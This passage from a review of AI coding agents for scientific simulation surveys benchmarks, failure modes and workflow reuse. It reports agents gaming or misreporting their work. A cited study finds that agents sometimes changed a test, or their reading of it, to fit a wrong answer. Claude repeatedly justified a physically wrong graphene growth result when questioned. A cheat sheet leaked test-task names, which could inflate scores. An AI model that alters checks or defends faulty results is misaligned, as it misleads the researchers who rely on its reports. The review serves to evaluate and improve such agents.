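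The agent also struggled to choose the right values when the briefs were complete. A language model sorted the agent's mistakes on the easier GEOS tasks by type. Adding the cheat sheet and validator reduced the number of runs whose main fault was a missing section from 6 to 3 out of 51, but the number whose main fault was a wrong value only fell from 12 to 11. The researchers think this is because the right value often depends on knowledge of the field that neither the rules of the input language nor the documentation contains.

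### Recognising a wrong result

In the graphene study, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 m/s. The correct value follows from a short calculation. The supply was 1.675 cubic centimetres of gas per second, measured at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. At the pressure and temperature of the inlet, the same gas takes up about a thousand times as much space. Dividing by the cross-section of the tube gives

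$$u=\frac{1.675\times10^{-6}\times\frac{101325}{106.6}\times\frac{300}{273}}{5.07\times10^{-4}}\approx 3.45\ \text{m/s}$$

The test for that stage missed the error because it compared the speed in the middle of the tube with the speed at the inlet. Both speeds were about four times too high, so their ratio was still right. The error went unnoticed through 13 more prompts, until the final stage. Chiang and He call this silent drift. Their remedy is to check every number by an independent calculation when it first enters the model.

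Claude made a different kind of mistake in a run that included the literature instructions. Its first version of the surface reaction left out the slowdown in graphene growth that should occur as less bare copper remains. It also left out hydrogen etching, which one of the instructions had required. After a correction, a later version inverted the formula for gas density, and graphene covered 98.5% of the foil within half a second. Chiang and He estimate that this was about 200 times too fast. The rate they give for their corrected model implies a time constant of about half an hour, which would make the error even larger.

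The faulty simulation had converged and conserved mass almost perfectly. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude justified it with the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas delivers material. Claude responded to a second prompt with a more detailed version of the same argument, and to a third with a different argument for the same conclusion. Only a manual check of the equations and code revealed the errors. Someone who had first estimated how long the growth should take would have had good reason to distrust a result of half a second, however convincing the explanation.

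Newer models have similar trouble checking their own work, as Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found in November. They asked agents to write code for 17 finite-element problems and test it before submission. The six models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 249 cases, the submitted code failed an independent evaluation, and a panel of language models examined how the agent had checked it:

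- In 73% of these cases, the agent's tests left out relevant conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a program for vibrating structures only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh.
- In 70%, the agent relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, which can hold even when the numbers are wrong.
- In 28.5%, the test contained the same mistake as the code.
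- In 12%, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the wrong answer.

The percentages overlap, and they describe only the failures.

Models that write good code don't always write good tests. Working without tools, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1% of attempts, the best result of 15 models, but only 49.9% of the tests it wrote accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on code and 82.6% on tests. Hamdi and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 test it without seeing the source. Of 85 programs, 79 were correct, so a second model can do part of a specialist's checking, although Claude Fable 5.1 had also approved the six that were wrong.

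Specialists make mistakes too. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gave someone with eight years' experience of PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator, 75 multiple-choice questions that each required running a simulation. The specialist got 60 right and 2 wrong, and declined to answer the other 13 because the simulation matched none of the four options. Almost all the failures therefore came from setting up the simulation, not from reading its output, and the specialist was aware of 13 of the 15. However, the test involved only one person, and having four options to compare against makes a faulty simulation much easier to notice than it would be in practice.

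### Writing the knowledge down

Specialists can help many people they never meet by writing down rules, as in the four literature instructions in the graphene study, or in tutorials. Without tutorials, the best coding agent Shi and Zhang tested solved 80.9% of the FoamBench cases. It solved 92.7% when it could open tutorials from a list, and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one first.

FoamBench may exaggerate the benefit, because its cases are adapted from OpenFOAM's official tutorials. On 45 tasks for PyChrono, a program for simulating mechanical systems, compulsory reading raised the success rate only from 48.9% to 55.6%, and optional reading didn't help. The agent sometimes copied every setting from a tutorial and missed a boundary condition that the task implied. To prevent this, Shi and Zhang put some engineering judgement into their prompt template. The template required the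 agent to compare the task with the tutorial on points such as mesh resolution and boundary conditions, and to list every difference before writing a file.

Making knowledge available doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. In an earlier version of SIGA, the agent had to look up cheat-sheet material with a search tool, and it never did so in the test runs. The material helped only after the researchers put it into the model's permanent instructions. Chiang and He similarly found that the assistants followed a rule from the literature more reliably when the prompt stated it as a requirement than when it appeared as background information.

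Language models can also do some of the writing. One compiled SIGA's cheat sheet from the records of 18 earlier runs, but it mainly covers how to operate the software. Much of what specialists know about judging results has never been written down, so someone has to get it from them first.

Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, tried to build specialists' knowledge into an AI agent at Siemens, for software that runs many simulations to find a good design. They interviewed one specialist in the software and one in data visualisation, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They turned clear if–then rules into Python functions and put guidelines that call for judgement into the model's instructions. Under one rule, a study is finished only when the quantities it optimises have stopped changing. The visualisation specialist added that a plot should show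 converged quantities as solid lines and the others as dashed lines.

Twelve evaluators rated the resulting plots in five scenarios. The agent with the rules averaged 2.60 out of 3, against 0.85 for a model that could only search code examples and manuals. In one scenario, the model without the rules plotted 14 quantities on a single axis that reached $10^{99}$, so the curves appeared as a flat line. The agent with the rules also improved on an engineer's plot that used the same solid lines for converged and unconverged quantities.

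The rules cover plots of finished results, not the choice of physics, and the agent still fell short of an expert in places. One expert's plot highlighted a cheap steel design among lighter aluminium ones, while the agent's version was less useful for choosing a design. The agent also couldn't detect outliers. The evaluators ranged from a simulation expert with 20 years of experience to a business economist with one year of Python, so their average rating doesn't show how a panel of specialists would judge the engineering.

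Written rules can reduce how often a team needs to consult a specialist, but the team still needs someone who notices when a new problem falls outside the rules and can add to them.

### Gaining and losing skill

Specialists learn much of this by running simulations themselves and finding out why they went wrong. With the literature instructions, debugging fell from about 50% to about 15% of GPT's final stage of the graphene project. This saved the researcher a lot of effort, but it may have removed some practice in recognising wrong physics. The study didn't test what the researcher had learned.

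The experiments that measure learning involve programming, study tasks and puzzles rather than simulation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In the one closest to simulation work, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, much as a geoscientist might learn GEOS. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. Engineers who engaged with the material while using the AI tended to retain more than those who delegated the work to it. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

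AI help can also improve learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. The review also describes trials with 1,222 people in total, where AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

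*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed, though they may already have been weaker at the puzzles. The assistant was simulated and the experiment measured only short-term learning, so the study is weak evidence about a skill that takes years to build.

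These experiments suggest that a newcomer who asks an agent why a boundary condition is needed will learn more than one who only asks for a finished input deck. The experiments measured how people learn new material, not whether experienced simulation engineers lose skills they already have.

Employers may find it hard to tell what each engineer has learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one has used it to support practice and the other to avoid practice. Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt, so it isn't certain who used AI. The same argument applies to simulation, where a correct input deck doesn't show whether the engineer who delivered it could have spotted an inlet speed four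 times too high. To find out, an employer would have to test the engineer on a faulty simulation without AI.

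## Can an automated workflow be reused on other tasks and other simulators?

The Leeds wind study would leave a folder with the geometry, the input files for 108 flow calculations and the scripts that ran them. How much of it someone can reuse depends on how the next study differs.

| What changes | Example | What carries over | What someone has to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The council wants the same calculation repeated a year later | Every file, as long as the same software still runs | Nothing |
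| Parameters or geometry | The developer adds two storeys | Templates, scripts and checks | The mesh, and a check that the old settings still suit it |
| Physics, in the same solver | The council also asks how traffic fumes spread | File conventions, some checks, written knowledge about the solver | The choice of models, the boundary conditions and their tests |
| Solver | A client insists on a commercial program instead of OpenFOAM | Knowledge of wind, physical checks such as the mass balance, the general-purpose agent | All input files, and all notes on the old solver's conventions |

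### Workflow managers before language models

Materials scientists were working on reusable workflows well before language models could help. Many of their studies begin with the same step, relaxation, which moves the atoms of a crystal or molecule until the forces on them almost vanish. They often compute these forces with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method available in many programs. The workflow managers AiiDA and atomate2 run such calculations in large numbers.

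AiiDA automatically records the inputs, software and steps that produced each result, known as its provenance. According to *AiiDA 1.0, a scalable computational infrastructure for automated reproducible workflows* (2020), it stores every calculation and workflow in a graph, along with their inputs and outputs, and can handle tens of thousands of tasks an hour. A user can trace a final energy back through the graph to the original crystal structure.

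Workflow managers also let programmers write the response to a known error once and reuse it. In an example from *AiiDA* (2015), one workflow restarts and repairs a DFT calculation until it converges, and larger workflows can use it as a single step. Custodian, an error-handling library, has fixes for dozens of common errors in two quantum chemistry programs, VASP and Q-Chem. Atomate2 also builds complicated workflows from simple ones. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) shows how Atomate2's workflow for the Grüneisen parameter, which describes how a crystal's vibrations change with its volume, extends the workflow for the vibrations themselves.

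Moving to another solver took more work. *Common workflows for computing material properties using different quantum engines* (Huber, Bosoni and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared interface for relaxation in eleven programs. The user supplies a structure, specifies what can move, and picks one of three accuracy levels: fast, moderate or precise. Code written by experts in each program translates these choices into that program's own settings. A chemist can run a reasonable calculation in an unfamiliar program, and an expert can still inspect and change every setting before it starts.

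Huber and colleagues tested all eleven programs by computing the energy difference between flat and pyramid-shaped ammonia, and the results differed only slightly. The relaxation failed in one program, FLEUR, so they gave it structures that another program had relaxed. The common interface also doesn't cover everything the programs can do. It defines eight types of relaxation, but only two work in all eleven programs, and one of those is no relaxation.

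Even changing a parameter between runs can make their results impossible to compare. To find out how a crystal's energy depends on its volume, a workflow computes the energy at several volumes. The interface normally chooses some numerical settings to suit the volume, so the settings could differ between runs. Huber and colleagues had to add an option that makes later runs use the same settings as the first.

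An expert has to write and maintain all of this for each program. The paper by Huber and colleagues, which covers one common building block and two workflows that use it, has 26 authors. Atomate2 doesn't support every workflow with every solver. The developers of the DFT program Abinit were still moving some older workflows into it when they published *Abinit 2025* (2025).

The software that a workflow runs on can also go out of use. In *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator*, Rosen, Goyal and colleagues (2026) count more than 300 workflow engines, the programs that schedule and track jobs, but note that far fewer are still actively maintained. Most workflow libraries depend on a single engine. Rosen and colleagues wrote their library as ordinary Python functions that run on any of six engines, or without one, so the scientific code remains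 usable if developers stop maintaining one of the engines.

### Building a case once and replaying it

An agent can now do much of the programming. In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used an agent running on GPT-5.5 to compare designs for a fuel injector. Working with an engineer, the agent built a "case bundle" containing the solver settings, meshing and run scripts, code that processes the results, and review notes. The engineer checked the first three geometries, including their inlet labels, mesh quality and results. The agent then turned the repeated steps into scripts and applied them to 137 more geometries.

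All 140 simulations finished. Several things went wrong, such as output files appearing in an unexpected folder, but the agent corrected the scripts and the corrections applied to every later geometry. Under Xiao and colleagues' rules, a geometry that breaks the procedure goes back to the engineer. Xiao and colleagues counted a simulation as complete when the solver reached its end time and the expected files existed, which doesn't show that the computed spray angles are right.

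Four other models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each replayed the bundle on one geometry, and all four succeeded. The runs took 56 to 145 tool calls and cost $0.12 to $2.31. For changes of geometry, a good set of files seems to matter more than which model runs them, though one geometry per model is a small test.

### Fixed graphs and free coding

Some systems follow a fixed procedure for standard jobs and can write a new one for others. *El Agente Potente* (Ko, Bai et al., 2026) describes an agent that simulates atoms using machine-learning potentials, which are models trained on quantum-mechanical results to estimate forces much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations can. For standard jobs, the agent uses a typed execution graph, a fixed network of steps that each accept only certain kinds of data. A language model converts the request into the graph's input format and picks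 from nine kinds of calculation, and ordinary Python code does the rest. For other jobs, the agent writes a new program, calling the existing functions where it can.

The graph reproduces its results well. Ko and colleagues calculated the stiffness and heat capacity of 500 crystals, running the graph five times and a hand-written script five times. The two sets of results were almost identical. The calculation for one crystal occasionally failed with both methods.

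The coding mode can do jobs that the graph doesn't cover. When asked to compare three potentials on 1,000 crystals, the agent wrote the program and completed all 3,000 calculations. In another task, it had to determine how hydrogen attaches to an iron surface, without being told how to model the surface or where to place the hydrogen. It built a block of 160 atoms, identified 49 possible positions and used symmetry to reduce them to four.

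To test whether a fixed procedure helps, Ko and colleagues compared the graph with Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code could use a library of instructions and tools introduced in *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (2026), but it had to assemble the procedure itself in every run. Each system simulated carbon dioxide uptake in HKUST-1, a porous material, five times.

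| | El Agente Potente, fixed graph | Claude Code with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake in the five runs (mmol/g) | 1.72 to 2.08 | 0.54 to 2.16 |
| Tool calls per run | 1 | 17 to 30 |
| Average time | 6.4 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Average cost | $0.15 | $0.64 |

In five runs with the same material and the same request, Claude Code's highest result was four times its lowest. If the runs had been for different materials, a chemist might have concluded that one was four times as good as another. Relaxing the material first doesn't explain the spread, because only one run did this and its result was neither the highest nor the lowest. The simulations were short, so random sampling probably explains part of the spread. The two systems also used different potentials, and the one Claude Code chose may give noisier results.

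The graph's consistent answer wasn't accurate either. Its average uptake of 1.88 mmol/g is less than half the measured values of about 4.1 to 4.2 mmol/g. Ko and colleagues treat both sets of results as rough values for screening. They recommend free coding for developing a new procedure and a fixed graph for running it repeatedly.

### Carrying written knowledge to new physics

A new physical problem needs new models and boundary conditions, so an old script is of limited use. Written advice can be reused more widely. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores CFD knowledge in separate text files called skills, which an agent opens when it plans a case, makes a mesh or diagnoses a failure. People or software can revise these files without changing the agent.

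They tested the skills on 63 FoamBench tasks in OpenFOAM, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To be accepted, a simulation had to finish, be numerically sound and give the requested quantities within set tolerances. These requirements are stricter than those for Shi and Zhang's FoamBench results, and the model is weaker, so the success rates aren't comparable.

| Version | Finished | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
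| No skills, no repair | 49 of 63 | 23 of 63 |
| Skills, no repair | 51 of 63 | 31 of 63 |
| Skills and repair | 63 of 63 | 35 of 63 |

About as many simulations finished with the skill files as without them, but eight more gave acceptable results with the files. The version without the files also lacked some guidance on the order of work, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the files.

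Yin and colleagues then had an AI revise the skills using records of earlier attempts, and kept the revisions that scored better on a separate set of tasks. On 57 further tasks, the number accepted rose from 18 to 27. One revision added an instruction to check how often a simulation saves its data before interpreting the data. This helped in a simulation of heated fluid where the heat flows seemed out of balance. The heat flow had been saved only every 50 seconds, and sampling it every second reduced the apparent imbalance from 1.6% to 0.6%. An experienced engineer might make the same check in any simulation that changes over time.

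The gain was smaller in absolute terms on 25 harder tasks, which included flow around cars, pumps and collapsing bubbles. The revised skills raised the number of accepted tasks from 2 to 5. All the tests used one solver and one model, so they don't show whether the skills would help a different agent, which they were designed to do.

### Moving to another simulator

SIGA, the adapter that gives Claude Code its knowledge of GEOS, was also tried on OpenFOAM and on LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The same four parts (cheat sheet, search tool, validator and stop check) were kept, but each needed new contents. Unlike GEOS, OpenFOAM has no formal set of rules for the files in these tasks, so the new validator checks for required files, matching brackets, standard headers and important sections.

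On 30 OpenFOAM tasks with deepseek-v4-flash, Claude Code scored 0.681 without the adapter and 0.870 with the best combination, the search tool and the stop check. Averaged over the combinations, the stop check added 0.168 and each of the other parts changed the score by less than 0.01. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* explains this as the benefit of preventing missing files. But Claude Code had already produced every required file in all 30 tasks without the adapter. The score is

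$$\text{score}=0.7\times\text{text similarity}+0.3\times\text{share of required files}$$

With all files present, the last term is 0.3 in both cases, so the average text similarity must have risen from about 0.54 to 0.81. The stop check therefore improved the contents of the files, perhaps by making the agent complete missing sections. The score only measures how similar the text is to a reference case, so it doesn't show whether the computed flow improved.

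Different parts of the adapter helped with LAMMPS. An AI judge scored the scripts for nine tasks from 0 to 10. With deepseek-v4-flash, the average rose from 4.56 without the adapter to 7.78 with all four parts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already had more built-in knowledge of LAMMPS, the best combinations of parts raised the average only from 6.33 to 6.89. The scripts were nearly always complete, so the stop check had few unfinished scripts to catch. The mistakes were wrong values, such as the spacing between atoms where LAMMPS expects a density.

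The researchers attribute the largest effect with deepseek-v4-flash, 2.13 points, to the cheat sheet. However, every version with any part of the adapter had the cheat sheet, so this figure also includes the effects of the other parts. The evidence for the search tool is clearer because two pairs of versions differed only in whether they had it. It added 0.56 points in one pair and 1.78 in the other, but a similar tool had slightly lowered scores on the easier GEOS tasks. A team moving to a new solver would therefore have to test the parts again to know which ones help. These transfer tests used only one run per version, so small differences mean little.

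Moving the adapter to another model was easier, because nobody had to rewrite it. On 17 GEOS tasks, the cheat sheet and validator raised MiniMax-M2.7's score from 0.821 to 0.867 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.768 to 0.797. The AI-rewritten version lowered Gemini's score slightly, to 0.757. These results also come from single runs.

Physical checks should be easier to transfer than input files. MarkovSim, the harness for structural simulations, separates knowledge of physics from knowledge of the solver. Lei and colleagues say that only the agent that builds and runs the model needs to know the solver. *GURU* (2026) reports a similar division in a CFD system. To use a production solver for air vehicles, the system's setup and post-processing agents had to learn from that solver's documentation and examples, but the checks before and after each run stayed the same. The paper gives no results for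 the production solver, so it is unclear how well this worked.

An automated workflow may not yet work with some simulators. Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) argue in *Computational models of complex systems meet AI agents* that most simulators in their field, which includes epidemics and social networks, don't present their controls and outputs in a form that a text-based agent can readily use. Someone would first have to build a suitable interface.

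### Repetition or range

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published studies in 12 research areas. The best of ten agent configurations averaged 59% of the available credit across 93 tasks, but fully reproduced only 13 of the studies. An agent that can work in many areas is useful for starting on an unfamiliar problem, but it may not yet be able to complete the work.

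A specialist's judgement also carries over to new problems. A geoscientist who understands how carbon dioxide displaces brine can use that understanding with GEOS or any other solver. But a skill file is easier to share than a specialist's judgement, because a company can copy it to a hundred computers in seconds.

Teams can combine a fixed workflow with an agent by letting the agent write only the new part. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the agent writes a program that searches for good molecules, and the program sends every candidate through the same fixed workflow graph with the same settings, so differences between candidates can't come from differences in procedure. *Automatic amplitude generation with DiaGen* (2026) recommends a similar division for particle physics, with the agent preparing the inputs and a tested program doing the core calculation.

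Ordinary code doesn't always produce the same output on every run, though. While preparing DiaGen for release, its developers asked a coding agent to check that the program did. The agent found that the program sorted some items by their position in memory, which can change from run to run. The DiaGen paper also warns that identical results can still be wrong.

### How reuse spreads mistakes

Suppose that a simulation procedure has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and a team has 140 designs to test. If an agent writes a new procedure for each design and the errors are independent, about seven results will be wrong:

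$$0.05\times140=7$$

With one shared procedure, the expected number of wrong results is also seven, but there is a 95% chance that none are wrong and a 5% chance that all 140 are. An error in all 140 is harder to notice than seven isolated errors, which might stand out, because the results agree. If the error shifts every result by the same percentage, the team may still pick the best design but could misjudge whether that design meets a safety limit. However, the engineer has only one procedure to check, and one correction fixes all later results.

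Procedures that an agent writes separately can share errors because the agent draws on the same sources each time. In all five of its carbon dioxide runs, Claude Code chose the same potential because a comment in a program file called it the recommended default. Ko and colleagues believe this choice explains why Claude Code's results differed from those of El Agente Potente.

A default setting that suits most problems can be wrong for a particular one. The common interface that Huber and colleagues built leaves out magnetism unless the user asks for it, so a newcomer who relaxes a block of iron with the default settings will simulate non-magnetic iron, possibly without noticing. El Agente Potente had a related problem when it studied hydrogen on iron. It used a potential trained on data that left out magnetism, so Ko and colleagues warn against relying on the calculated binding energy.

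Agents also copy settings from tutorials. In one EasyFoam test, the task called for 500 iterations, but the solver stopped normally after 145 because the agent had copied a stopping rule from a tutorial. The version without repair detected the conflict but left the rule in place, while the full version removed it and reran the simulation.

When somebody finds a bad default, the team needs to know which earlier studies used it. AiiDA's records are valuable for this, since *Workflows in AiiDA* (2020) lists easy searching of stored provenance among the design requirements. But a record of a value doesn't always show where the value came from. Huber and colleagues' system doesn't track how the common interface turns a user's choices into settings for a particular program. The GEOS system built by Taverniers and colleagues keeps the request, the input files and the logs, but it doesn't link each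 value to its origin. Someone reusing the input files can't easily tell whether a permeability came from the original request, an example file or the language model's guess.

Reused notes can also make an agent look better in tests than it is. An early version of SIGA's cheat sheet, compiled from records of previous runs, contained the names of 13 of the 17 tasks the researchers used to compare versions of the adapter. An agent might recognise those tasks and do well on them without being better at new ones. The researchers added a program that rejects any notes containing the names of test files.

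A search for names can't detect advice that fits the test too closely. The ten "task-specific critical pitfalls" in the LAMMPS cheat sheet include the commands for simulating a sheared fluid and the syntax for measuring diffusion, and the nine test tasks included both kinds of simulation. Some of the improvement from 4.56 to 7.78 may therefore not carry over to other LAMMPS problems.

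## Does a run that finishes give a right answer?

Published success rates for simulation agents range from 0% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from what researchers count as a success. For the Leeds wind study, a success could mean any of the following:

- The run finishes: the solver reaches its end time and writes its files.
- The run converges: the numerical solution settles, and as much air leaves the domain as enters it.
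- The result matches a reference: the wind speeds agree with a trusted calculation or a measurement.
- Someone else can recompute the reported number: the wind speed at the café follows from the saved data and scripts.
- The conclusion holds: the terrace really is calm enough for its intended use.

A study can pass one of these checks and fail the next. *CFD Forge* (2026) notes that most fluid dynamics agents count an error-free run as a success and score its accuracy afterwards, or leave the judgement to a language model or a person.

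### What the published rates count

Feng, Xu and Chu (2025), in *OpenFOAMGPT 2.0*, reported a 100% success rate for a system running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, provided that the user's request was well formulated. The figure covers 455 simulations from five case studies: channel flow with one fluid and with two, flow through a porous material with one fluid and with two, and air flow around a motorcycle. Most of the simulations were repeats. The researchers ran each series several times to check whether the results stayed the same, and ran one set-up 100 times in a row. There were at most 129 different set-ups, and 100 of those were the same porous material at different pressures.

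The 100% that Feng and colleagues report is a rate of finished and repeatable runs. They also set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its output nearly the same each time, so a mistake in the input files would recur as reliably as a correct setting. They have some evidence of accuracy. In the simplest case, the computed flow agreed with the exact solution, and in the porous material the system refined the mesh until the permeability changed by less than 2%. For the motorcycle, they report drag at ten speeds but don't compare it with a measurement.

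The agent in *AutoFOAM* (Neelan and Seshaditya, 2026) also reached 100%, handling all 110 test requests without a fatal error from OpenFOAM. It chose the expected solver for 106 of them. All the requests were within the seven solvers and 13 types of geometry that the agent supports.

They also scored each run from 0 to 1, and the average was only 0.64. Up to 0.8 of the score depends on convergence, and the rest on conserving mass, choosing the right solver and having valid boundaries. Many runs therefore fell short on numerical grounds, although the score also deducts points for slow runs. No part of it compares the result with a measurement or a published solution. Neelan and Seshaditya call this the "physics-validation gap", and their example is a converged run with the wrong drag coefficient:

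$$C_d=\frac{D}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho u^2 A}$$

Here $D$ is the drag force, $\rho$ the density of the air, $u$ the reference speed and $A$ the frontal area. If the force is right but someone enters half the true reference speed, the coefficient is four times too large, and the solver still converges. The error can also spread, because AutoFOAM uses its high-scoring runs as training data for the next version.

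In *Foam-Agent 2.0*, Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) reported that 88.2% of 110 OpenFOAM cases ran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.1% with GPT-4o. They judged accuracy by comparing images from three cases with an expert's solutions, and the images closely matched. Shi and Zhang appear to have compared this same 88.2% with Claude Code's 96.4%. If so, Claude Code's real lead is probably larger than eight points, because its cases also had to match a reference.

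Qu and colleagues, who developed another OpenFOAM agent called ChatCFD, reported that 82.1% of its simulations ran successfully and 68.1% were physically faithful, meaning that they passed checks on the conditions, physical models and flow features. If both figures cover the same cases, about one in six of the finished simulations failed the physical checks. The cases came from OpenFOAM's tutorials and wiki, some with altered settings. *PhyNiKCE* (2026), which describes a system built on ChatCFD, puts the accuracy of such agents at about 30% on complex cases from the research literature.

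These percentages come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Yin and colleagues, who developed EasyFoam, reran three older systems on the same 126 FoamBench tasks, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A task again had to pass all three tests in the table to be accepted.

| System | Finished | Numerically sound | Right quantity | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
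| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 94 | 55 | 52 |

Foam-Agent finished many more tasks than ChatCFD, but ChatCFD produced four times as many acceptable results. EasyFoam finished 72 of 100 harder tasks, but only 6 of its results were acceptable. The older systems finished between 8 and 27 of those tasks, and none of their results were acceptable.

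Yin and colleagues built the winning system and set the criteria, and the developers of Foam-Agent had tested Foam-Agent with other models. The criteria also treat missing evidence as a failure. In some of the 70 tasks that Foam-Agent finished but whose results were not accepted, it may have computed a reasonable flow but never saved the quantity the task asked for.

### Can anyone recompute the number?

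Qu and colleagues built UrbanWind-AgentBench (November 2026), a benchmark of 200 tasks, around missing evidence. They tested agents on the 30 tasks that have independent reference solutions. One of these is about meshing, 13 are about boundary conditions such as the wind entering the domain, and 16 are flow simulations. In half of the 30 tasks, the agent must compare the results of two or three simulations.

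Each task is worth 100 points. Sixty of them are for structure, and an agent can earn these whether or not its numbers are right:

| Structural item | Points |
|---|---|
| All the required files are there | 15 |
| A program can read the files | 10 |
| Records show which commands and software produced the results | 15 |
| The raw solver output is included | 10 |
| Each reported number points to its source | 5 |
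| A note gives the conclusion, the evidence and the limits | 5 |

The other 40 points are for the numbers, and how they are divided depends on the task. In one task about the wind entering the domain, 12 points are for sound raw data, 8 for reported arrays that match the raw data, 5 for a main result that the scoring program can recompute, and 15 for agreement with a reference hidden from the agent.

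The base agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ran commands in a simple loop and attempted each task once. It scored at least 60 on 28 of the 30 tasks, including exactly 60 on 22, but earned numerical credit on only six.

Qu and colleagues then ran the same model inside WindPilot, a framework that checks the work before the agent can submit it. WindPilot turns the task's requirements into a checklist and records which run produced each file. Ordinary code then compares the settings with the requirements and the reported arrays with the raw data. If the work passes, the same language model checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The agent has to fix any problem that either check finds.

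| | Base agent | With WindPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least 60 points | 28 | 29 |
| Tasks with numerical credit | 6 | 17 |
| Tasks with at least 80 points | 3 | 10 |
| Tasks with full marks | 0 | 3 |
| Mean score | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Mean number of commands | 130 | 105 |

The mean scores make the base agent look better than it was, because a task can earn 60 points without any correct numbers. If every task above 60 had full structural marks, the base agent averaged about 4 of the 40 numerical points and WindPilot about 13. The 10-point gain in the mean score is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 16.7.

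Scores improved after Qu and colleagues added the checks. Giving the agent an isolated workspace and stating the requirements more prominently made no difference. On the 28 tasks with scores for both versions, the mean was 62.3 with these changes and 62.6 without them. Adding the checks, the review and better time management raised the mean to 70.5, and further checks on the files and main results raised it to 72.5.

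Most errors that the programmed checks found were clerical. Of 101 distinct errors, 62 were missing or unreadable files and 15 were mismatches between reported and raw data. The agent had fixed 97 of the 101 by the last check. Tasks about the incoming wind and boundary conditions improved most, from a mean of 56.5 to 75.0. The flow simulations, which are closest to the Leeds study, barely improved, from 67.4 to 68.6.

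Some of WindPilot's success may come from how the benchmark awards points. The same team designed WindPilot and the benchmark, and both compare reported arrays with raw data. An agent that passes WindPilot's checks has already done part of what earns points, even though the reference values stay hidden until the end.

### One repaired task

One task was to run three simulations of wind in a city, one with neutral air and two with different heating, and compare how air moves vertically. The base agent ran all three and submitted its results after 137 commands. It left the raw velocity data from the first simulation out of its list of evidence, so the scoring program couldn't recompute the main result, and the agent got 60 points.

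WindPilot's agent first declared the task finished at command 92, and its files passed the programmed checks. The AI reviewer noticed that the heat flow at the ground didn't match the requirements. The reported errors in mass conservation also differed from those in the solver's log. The agent corrected the boundary condition and ran all three simulations again.

At command 115, the agent declared for the second time that the task was finished. The reviewer found that the records didn't identify the actual solver runs and that the saved processing steps couldn't reproduce the reported numbers. The agent linked the results to the final runs, supplied the missing script and submitted at command 130. It received 85 points.

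The repaired result earned 25 of the 40 numerical points: 12 for raw data, 8 for the arrays and 5 for the main result. The missing 15 match the points available in the incoming-wind task for agreement with the reference, so the repaired result probably still disagreed with it. However, someone else could now recompute the result and look for the reason.

### Unusable is not the same as wrong

Qu and colleagues call a result usable if an independent program can recompute the reported numbers from the raw output. In practice, they count any result that earned at least some of the 40 points for numerical credit. The six tasks counted for the base agent are therefore those where the scoring program could confirm at least something about the numbers.

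In the other 24 tasks, the physics may have been right or wrong. Suppose the Leeds consultant reports 5.7 m/s at the café door but has deleted the simulation data. The figure may well be right, but the council can't confirm that the doorway meets its limit of 6 m/s, and the consultant can't correct the figure if someone finds an error in the wind statistics.

Full marks don't prove that the physics is right either, because the reference values come from other OpenFOAM simulations. Matching them shows that the agent did the calculation much as the benchmark's developers did. Someone would still have to measure the wind around a real building to find out whether it behaves that way.

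### Errors that leave no trace

Small mistakes can be harder to notice than large ones. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation of moving atoms in which the user requests a time step of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent uses 1 femtosecond instead, the simulation takes longer but is still valid. At 10 femtoseconds, it crashes immediately. At 3 femtoseconds, it finishes and gives plausible but wrong thermodynamic results.

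A simulation can also finish with part of the problem missing, because the solver computes the flow around whatever is in the mesh. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) lists a mesh that doesn't properly represent an obstacle among the errors that agents find hard to deal with.

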